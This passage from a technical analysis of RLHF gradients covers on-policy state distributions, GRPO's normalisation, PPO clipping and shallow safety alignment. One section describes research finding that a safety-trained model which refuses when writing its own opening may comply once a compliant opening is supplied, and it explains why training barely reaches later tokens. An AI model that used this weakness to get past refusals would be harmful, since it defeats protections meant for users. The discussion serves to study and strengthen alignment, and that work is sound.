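Cai (2025) argues in *One Framework to Rule Them All* that RLHF researchers largely overlook reinforcement learning's basic requirement that states come from the distribution the current policy produces. RLHF instead draws prompts from a fixed dataset. Whether this is an omission depends on what counts as a state and on which policy generated the samples.

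| | Samples from the current policy | Samples from an older policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response as one action | Exact, since the prompt is the only state | Exact with the sequence-level ratio |
| Each token as an action | Exact, since sampled prefixes already follow $d^\pi$ | Prefixes follow $d^\mu$, which token-level ratios don't correct |

In the first row, the policy does not affect the states, so no distribution is missing. Cai makes this point too and concludes that the single-action view suits RLHF. In the lower left cell, the state distribution depends on $\theta$, but responses sampled from $\pi$ visit states with the right frequencies, so training needs no extra rollouts and no derivative of $d^\pi$. The criticism is correct only in the lower right cell.

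Cai then makes an error that matters in that cell. Adding a token to a prefix always gives the same new prefix, so the transitions are deterministic, and Cai's derivation drops the average over states:

$$\nabla_\theta V^\pi(s_0)=\sum_t\sum_a\nabla_\theta\pi(a\mid s_t)\,Q^\pi(s_t,a).$$

But the next state is certain only once we know the token, which the policy chooses at random. In the earlier two-token task, the inner sum for the second token is 1 after a right first token and 0 after a wrong one. The correct derivative is the average, 0.5. Without an average over prefixes, the formula doesn't determine which value to use. Cai still gets the correct whole-response gradient because the last step averages over complete responses from $\pi$, which restores the prefix probabilities.

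The same omission, of the average over states in the performance difference identity, leads Cai to recommend maximising the resulting expression directly, without a KL constraint. The expression is exact if the prefixes come from the current policy, but a fixed batch can't supply those, and with prefixes from the old policy it is the surrogate $L_\mu$. In the earlier task that rewards exactly one 1, maximising this surrogate without a limit produces a policy that never earns a reward.

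Cai's proposed method, generalised reinforce optimisation, also drops the importance ratio. With plain rewards as weights and samples from $\mu=(0.5,\,0.8)$, it gives derivatives of 0.67 and 0.44 in the two-token task at $\pi=(0.6,\,0.9)$. The token-level surrogate gives 0.8 and 0.5, and the true values are 0.9 and 0.6. Cai reports no experiments and invites others to test the method.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

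GRPO's normalisation changes the objective even when the samples are fresh and the gradient is exact. With rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ rather than the success probability $p$, at least for large groups. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several other methods also maximise a function $h(p)$ rather than $p$ itself.

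The argument covers any method that weights a response according to whether it is correct and how many others in its group are correct. When the number of other correct responses is fixed, every correct response has the same weight $b$ and every wrong one has the same weight $a$, so the average update is $(b-a)\nabla_\theta p$. Averaging over that number gives $h'(p)\nabla_\theta p$ for some function $h$.

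The slope $h'(p)$ is the weight a prompt gets relative to its weight under plain expected reward. In the table below, *rejection sampling* trains only on the correct responses and averages their scores.

| Method | $h(p)$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, large group | $\log p$ | 100 | 10 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
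| GRPO, large group | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| GRPO, group of 8 | a polynomial | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Division by the variance, large group | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |

In the large-group limit, GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Suppose an update raises the success rate on one prompt from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers it on another from 0.95 to 0.935. Expected reward rises, but GRPO's large-group objective falls. With groups of eight, the two changes almost exactly cancel. The weights are more even with small groups because many small groups contain only right or only wrong answers and so produce no update. Increasing the small constant that GRPO adds to the divisor also brings $h(p)$ closer to $p$.

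GRPO has to treat the mean and the divisor that normalise the advantages as constants when it computes the gradient. The average normalised advantage is zero for every policy, so its total derivative is zero. GRPO learns only because the trainer keeps the sampling term of this derivative and drops the direct term, which would cancel it.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to $p$ itself. With a single prompt, all the functions have the same optimum, and a flexible enough model would reach $p=1$ on every prompt whichever function is used. With many prompts and a model of limited capacity, they say, the practical effect of the choice is hard to predict.

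Their result covers only right-or-wrong rewards. A learned reward model can give many different scores, and then the mean no longer determines the standard deviation $\sigma$. Suppose a response earns 1 with probability $a$, 0.5 with probability $b$ and 0 otherwise. The large-group update has components $1/\sigma$ for $a$ and $1/(2\sigma)$ for $b$. If the update were the gradient of a function, its cross-derivatives would be equal, but at $a=b=0.25$ they are 0.88 and −0.88. In RLHF with a learned reward model, GRPO's normalised update is therefore generally not the gradient of any objective, even with fresh samples and no clipping.

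### Tokens that come after the reward is settled

A simple case distinguishes the properties that the exact and surrogate gradients share from the effects of clipping. If the first $t-1$ tokens of a response already determine its reward, the later tokens can't change it, so their contribution to the gradient of expected reward should be zero.

Under $J$, token $t$ has zero average gradient when the state $s_t$ already determines the reward, because the reward is then a constant and the token's score averages to zero. Shen and colleagues, in their survey of policy optimisation, use the same argument to prove that rewards received before a token add nothing to its average gradient. The unclipped token surrogate also gives zero, because $\rho_t$ converts the average over $\mu$'s tokens into an average over $\pi$'s tokens at the same state. Its states come from the wrong distribution, but this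 doesn't change the result because the average is zero at every such state.

This does not hold with PPO's clipping. Suppose the reward is already fixed and the next token is either A or B. The rollout policy gave each token a probability of 0.5, the current policy gives A a probability of 0.8, and the clipping range is 0.8 to 1.2. The scores are 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B.

| Advantage of the response | Gradient from A (ratio 1.6) | Gradient from B (ratio 0.4) | Average |
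|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 0, clipped | $0.4\times0.5\times(-0.8)=-0.16$ | −0.08 |
| −0.5 | $1.6\times(-0.5)\times0.2=-0.16$ | 0, clipped | −0.08 |

Without clipping, both averages would be zero. When ratios are outside the range, clipping leaves only the gradients that push them back towards 1, so the average gradient pulls the policy towards $\mu$ regardless of the reward. This pull disappears when all the ratios are inside the range. A KL penalty and dividing by length also give settled tokens a gradient, the latter because a token that ends the response changes the divisor.

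The same reasoning bears on safety training. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) recounts earlier findings that such training mainly changes the first few tokens of a response. A model may refuse a harmful request when it writes its own opening, yet comply if someone supplies a compliant one. *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) shows that the gradient at each position is the covariance between the score and the expected harm given the text so far. Once the text determines whether the response is harmful, this covariance is zero. If harm is treated as a negative reward, this is the policy gradient theorem written token by token, so the result holds for $J$ and, by the argument above, for the unclipped surrogate.

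The harm need not be settled after a bad opening, since the model could still stop and refuse. The state distribution provides a second reason for weak training there. Suppose the policy begins to comply with probability $c$ and, having begun, recovers with probability $q$. If a harmless response earns 1 and a harmful one earns 0, then

$$J=1-c(1-q),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=c.$$

As training lowers $c$ from 0.5 to 0.01, the gradient for learning to recover from a bad opening shrinks by a factor of 50. Recovery is still just as useful after a bad opening, but the policy rarely produces one. Starting some training responses from bad openings restores the gradient, but it changes the state distribution and therefore the objective.

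Lyu and colleagues offer another explanation, which concerns supervised training and DPO. Once a refusal has begun, the original model already predicts the rest with confidence, so there is little left to learn. They prove that if the next token has probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of the next-token distribution is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ bounds the gradient of the network's outputs before the softmax. Their measurements on two Llama models show probabilities rising after the first few tokens, and they describe values around 0.5 as already high for open-ended text. At $\epsilon=0.5$ the bound is $C$, so it doesn't establish that the gradient is small. Lyu and colleagues say that the measurements fit only a weaker version of the explanation.

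The two explanations imply different gradients at a late token that is hard to predict but doesn't affect harm, such as one that decides between two polite closings. Supervised training has a gradient there because it copies every token of the target, but the gradient of expected reward is zero.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) claims more broadly that the sequential loss concentrates gradients on early tokens under supervised training, RLHF and DPO alike. That can't be true of the expected-reward gradient in general. Suppose the reward depends only on the last token, and the policy chooses that token with the same probabilities whatever came before it. The earlier tokens then have no effect on expected reward, so on average the whole gradient comes from the last position. Position may still affect how large the scores are in a real network.

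*ShallowDefend* (2026) provides some evidence that the location of the decision matters. Its model assesses the request before deciding how to respond. The divergence between the safety-trained and untrained versions spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades. This pattern fits Young's result better than it fits an explanation based on position alone. It also fits the account of Lyu and colleagues, since text that follows a clear decision is easier to predict.

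### Four questions for a derivation

There are four things to check in any of these derivations: which distribution each average is over, which quantities are treated as constants, at which $\theta$ the equation holds, and whether the reward depends on $\theta$. Cai's formula, for example, omits the average over prefixes. Detaching a quantity can leave the gradient exact, as with Wang and colleagues' bonus at the rollout policy, or change the objective, as with GRPO's divisor. Many of the equations are exact only at $\pi=\mu$, so a proof that uses such a gradient throughout training needs fresh samples at every step.

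| Analysis | Samples from | Treated as constant | Where the gradient is exact | Does the reward depend on $\theta$? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razin and colleagues | Current policy | Reward model | Every $\theta$ | No |
| Young | Current policy | Harm of each response | Every $\theta$ | No |
| Davis and Recht on GRPO | Current policy | Group mean and divisor | Every $\theta$, for $h(p)$ | Only through the normalisation |
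| Wang and colleagues | Rollout policy | Bonus and $\delta$ | $\pi=\mu$, with $\delta$ fixed | Yes, through the bonus and $\delta$ |
| Cai | Unspecified for prefixes | Old advantages | Every $\theta$ with prefixes from $\pi$, only $\pi=\mu$ with prefixes from $\mu$ | No |
| *OmniVL-Guard* | Older policy | Sampled text, but not its reward | Nowhere in general | Assumed, though a finished response has a fixed score |

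A "no" in the last column applies only to one round of training. If developers retrain the reward model on the policy's outputs, even the exact gradients in the first two rows lack the influence term that Gauthier and colleagues derive.
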